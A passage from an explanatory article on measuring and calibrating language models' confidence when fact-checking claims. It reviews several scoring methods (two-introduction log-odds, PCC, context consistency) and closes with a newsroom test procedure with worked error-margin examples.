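1 / (1 + e^−(evidence + prior)),

where the prior is the log-odds that a claim in the set is true, or zero if half of them are. Suppose a five-token statement has a log probability of −12 after the "true" introduction and −14 after the "false" one. The evidence is 2 / 5 = 0.4, and the confidence is 0.60. If an odd spelling lowered both log probabilities by 5, the difference would still be 2. This is the main attraction of the method, since whatever makes a sentence unusual under both introductions cancels out. It cannot cancel an effect that differs between them.

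The researchers tested 12 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. The new score's average AUROC was 0.689, against 0.631 for the log probability after the "true" introduction alone, so the comparison helps. P(True), normalised over its two options, did about as well at 0.694. But the new score was better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.115 against 0.206 for P(True).

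Some of that advantage comes from scores that stay close to 0.5, as in the example. In Hindi and Thai, ECE was only about 0.06, but AUROC was 0.58 and 0.60, and the Brier score was almost the 0.25 that a constant 50% would get. Converting the scores to probabilities also lowered average ECE, from 0.145 to 0.115, but could not affect AUROC because it changes the level of the scores and not their order.

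The score still depends on form, as the comparison of set-ups shows.

| Set-up | Two introductions: ECE, AUROC | P(True): ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no chat template | 0.140, 0.736 | 0.182, 0.782 |
| Instruction-tuned, no template | 0.117, 0.678 | 0.197, 0.751 |
| Instruction-tuned, with template | 0.088, 0.652 | 0.239, 0.550 |

P(True) ranked statements better in the first two set-ups than in the last, where it was close to chance. Most people use these models in the last way. AUROC also fell for the two introductions, but by less, while their ECE improved.

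Calibration also depends on the share of false claims. When the researchers varied this share from 10% to 90% but kept the prior at zero, ECE rose to about 0.4 in the most extreme case. With the correct prior, it fell to as little as 0.04. A fact-checker who receives mostly dubious claims would have to estimate the share, which may change from week to week. The method also needs the probability of every token in the statement, so it can't be used with models that don't provide them.

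### Deciding when to look for evidence

A system can search for evidence first instead of sending every doubtful verdict to a person. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) presents PCC, a method that uses two signals to decide when to search.

*Certainty* is the gap between the total probability of words meaning "True" and the total for words meaning "False", except that it is set to 1 when the two most probable words both mean "True" or both mean "False". This exception can overstate the model's confidence. For example, if "True" has probability 0.40, "true" 0.31 and "False" 0.29, the gap is 0.42 but certainty is 1.

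For *consistency*, the model writes some explanations assuming the claim is true and others assuming it is false. Another model estimates how strongly the two groups contradict each other, and consistency is 1 minus the average contradiction. If the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned the correct answer should say the capital is Canberra under both assumptions. But it could still argue whichever side the prompt assigns, so low consistency can result from following the instruction. High consistency can result from explanations too vague to contradict each other.

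The system then does one of four things:

- **High certainty, high consistency:** it gives the verdict without searching.
- **High certainty, low consistency:** it writes a search query about the point on which the explanations disagree most.
- **Low certainty, high consistency:** it asks the model what information is missing and searches for that.
- **Low certainty, low consistency:** it searches repeatedly, checking after each round whether the evidence is sufficient.

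Wang and colleagues compared PCC with FIRE, an earlier system that searches when the model's stated confidence is low. Their measure, F1 for false claims, is high only if a system finds most of the false claims and is usually right when it calls a claim false. With GPT-4o, PCC raised F1 from 0.66 to 0.76 on HoVER, whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and from 0.58 to 0.62 on the scientific claims of SciFact. PCC also did better when the two systems used the same search module, so the confidence signal accounts for at least part of the gain. PCC did not always do better. With Mistral 7B on SciFact, for example, F1 fell from 0.57 to 0.53. The samples were small, with 190 claims from HoVER and 187 from SciFact.

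The case for combining the two signals is weaker. PCC had a lower ECE than stated confidence in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, but consistency alone had a lower ECE than PCC in nine of them. The researchers' table therefore contradicts their claim that PCC consistently had the lowest ECE of all the methods. PCC's ECE ranged from 0.13 to 0.33, so its scores can't serve as probabilities without further correction. The researchers recommend a broad search when certainty is low and consistency high, but the narrower search did better on two of the three datasets.

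PCC needs token probabilities, and its fixed thresholds may not suit other models or subjects, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They expect certainty to be less sensitive to wording than stated confidence is, but a preference for one answer word would directly affect certainty. The most serious errors are those that look certain and consistent, because the system then skips the search that might have exposed them.

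### Consistency across contexts

A proposal from August 2026 ignores the model's confidence and looks only at its answers. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put an irrelevant sentence on the same topic in front of a question. For example, "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" precedes a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They collect 30 answers to the plain question and 30 with such sentences added, then compute

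consistency = 1 − distance between the two sets of answers,

with the distance scaled to run from 0 to 1. Under a simple version of the distance, a model that says "Canberra" 90% of the time without the extra sentences and 60% of the time with them would score 0.70. On one question set, Wu and colleagues checked that the sentences didn't systematically raise or lower accuracy.

Across 16 models, the score separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.917 on simple maths problems, 0.823 on SimpleQA and only 0.597 on high-school statistics. On SimpleQA, its expected calibration error was 0.166, compared with 0.393 for agreement among repeated answers to the unchanged question. The added sentences evidently lead models to change some wrong answers that they would otherwise repeat.

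Irrelevant remarks cannot change an answer that the model has firmly learned. If a model had learned from its training text that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an irrelevant remark about Australian cities would not change its answer. All 60 answers could be "Sydney", giving the maximum consistency of 1. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be consistent and still wrong. They found a cluster of statistics questions on which the models were often wrong yet unusually consistent, and suggest shared misconceptions as the cause.

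Under this definition, a model can also score close to 1 when it is plainly unsure. If it guesses "Sydney" half the time and "Canberra" half the time, with or without the extra sentence, its two sets of answers are identical. It therefore helps to check how varied the answers are as well as whether they shift. The method requires 60 answers per question, plus the comparisons between them, so it suits an occasional audit better than routine use.

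### A test procedure

The checks below use claims with known answers. A newsroom would run them when it sets up the system and again whenever the model or the prompt changes, so publishing more claims doesn't require more checks. The request counts assume that one request returns both a verdict and a confidence.

| Check | What it detects | Extra calls per test claim |
|---|---|---|
| Use the exact prompt and chat template of the live system | A threshold that fits only some other prompt | 0 |
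| Swap the labels, so that A means "false" | A preference for a letter or a position | 1 |
| Ask about the denial | A habit of accepting or rejecting both statements | 1 |
| Reword the instruction five ways | Scores that depend on phrasing | 5 |
| Attribute the claim to a speaker, then put it in the assistant's turn | Deference, skepticism or overconfidence that depends on the source | 2 |
| Object without evidence, then repeat after a genuine correction | Confidence that no longer fits in later turns | 2 |
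| Keep labelled claims for every condition | Whether a change affects the level or the order | 0, but people must label the claims |

Including the original request, each claim takes 12 calls, so a test set of 500 claims takes 6,000. DINCO would make that many calls on 600 live claims.

Swapping the labels once can't separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first line; that takes two more calls. The denial should read "Is it true that Sydney is not the capital?", because "Isn't Sydney the capital?" invites agreement. The denial check is the only one in the table that can expose an error without an answer key. For the rewording test, the newsroom should keep the original verdict and rescore it, to avoid confusing changes in confidence with changes in the verdict. Later turns should include genuine corrections, since a system that never changes its answer after an objection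 would otherwise look ideal.

For each condition, the newsroom then computes AUROC and the share of accepted verdicts that are correct. If that share falls but AUROC holds steady, either a separate threshold for that condition or a correction such as RBCorr, which subtracts the average bias, should be enough. If AUROC falls, the prompt needs to change, for instance by presenting the model's answer as the user's. For later turns, a trained correction such as MTCal is another option if the model's activations are available. Kim and Kang's reporting checklist covers the settings to record with each threshold.

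Separate thresholds help only if the system can identify which condition applies. Suppose half of the newsroom's claims arrive under the tested wording and half under the new one, and the newsroom uses a threshold of 0.8 for both. Per 1,000 claims, it would accept 575 right verdicts and 125 wrong ones, so only 82% of accepted verdicts would be right, even if the difference between the wordings were a pure level shift. When the system can't identify the condition, the newsroom should choose one threshold using a labelled set that mixes the conditions in the same proportions as the live claims.

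The number of labelled claims limits how precisely we can measure the accuracy of accepted verdicts. If the system accepts 550 of 1,000 test verdicts and 91% of those are right, the 95% margin of error is about 2 points. If it accepts 55 of 100, the margin is about 8 points, so we could detect a fall to 76% but not to 87%.
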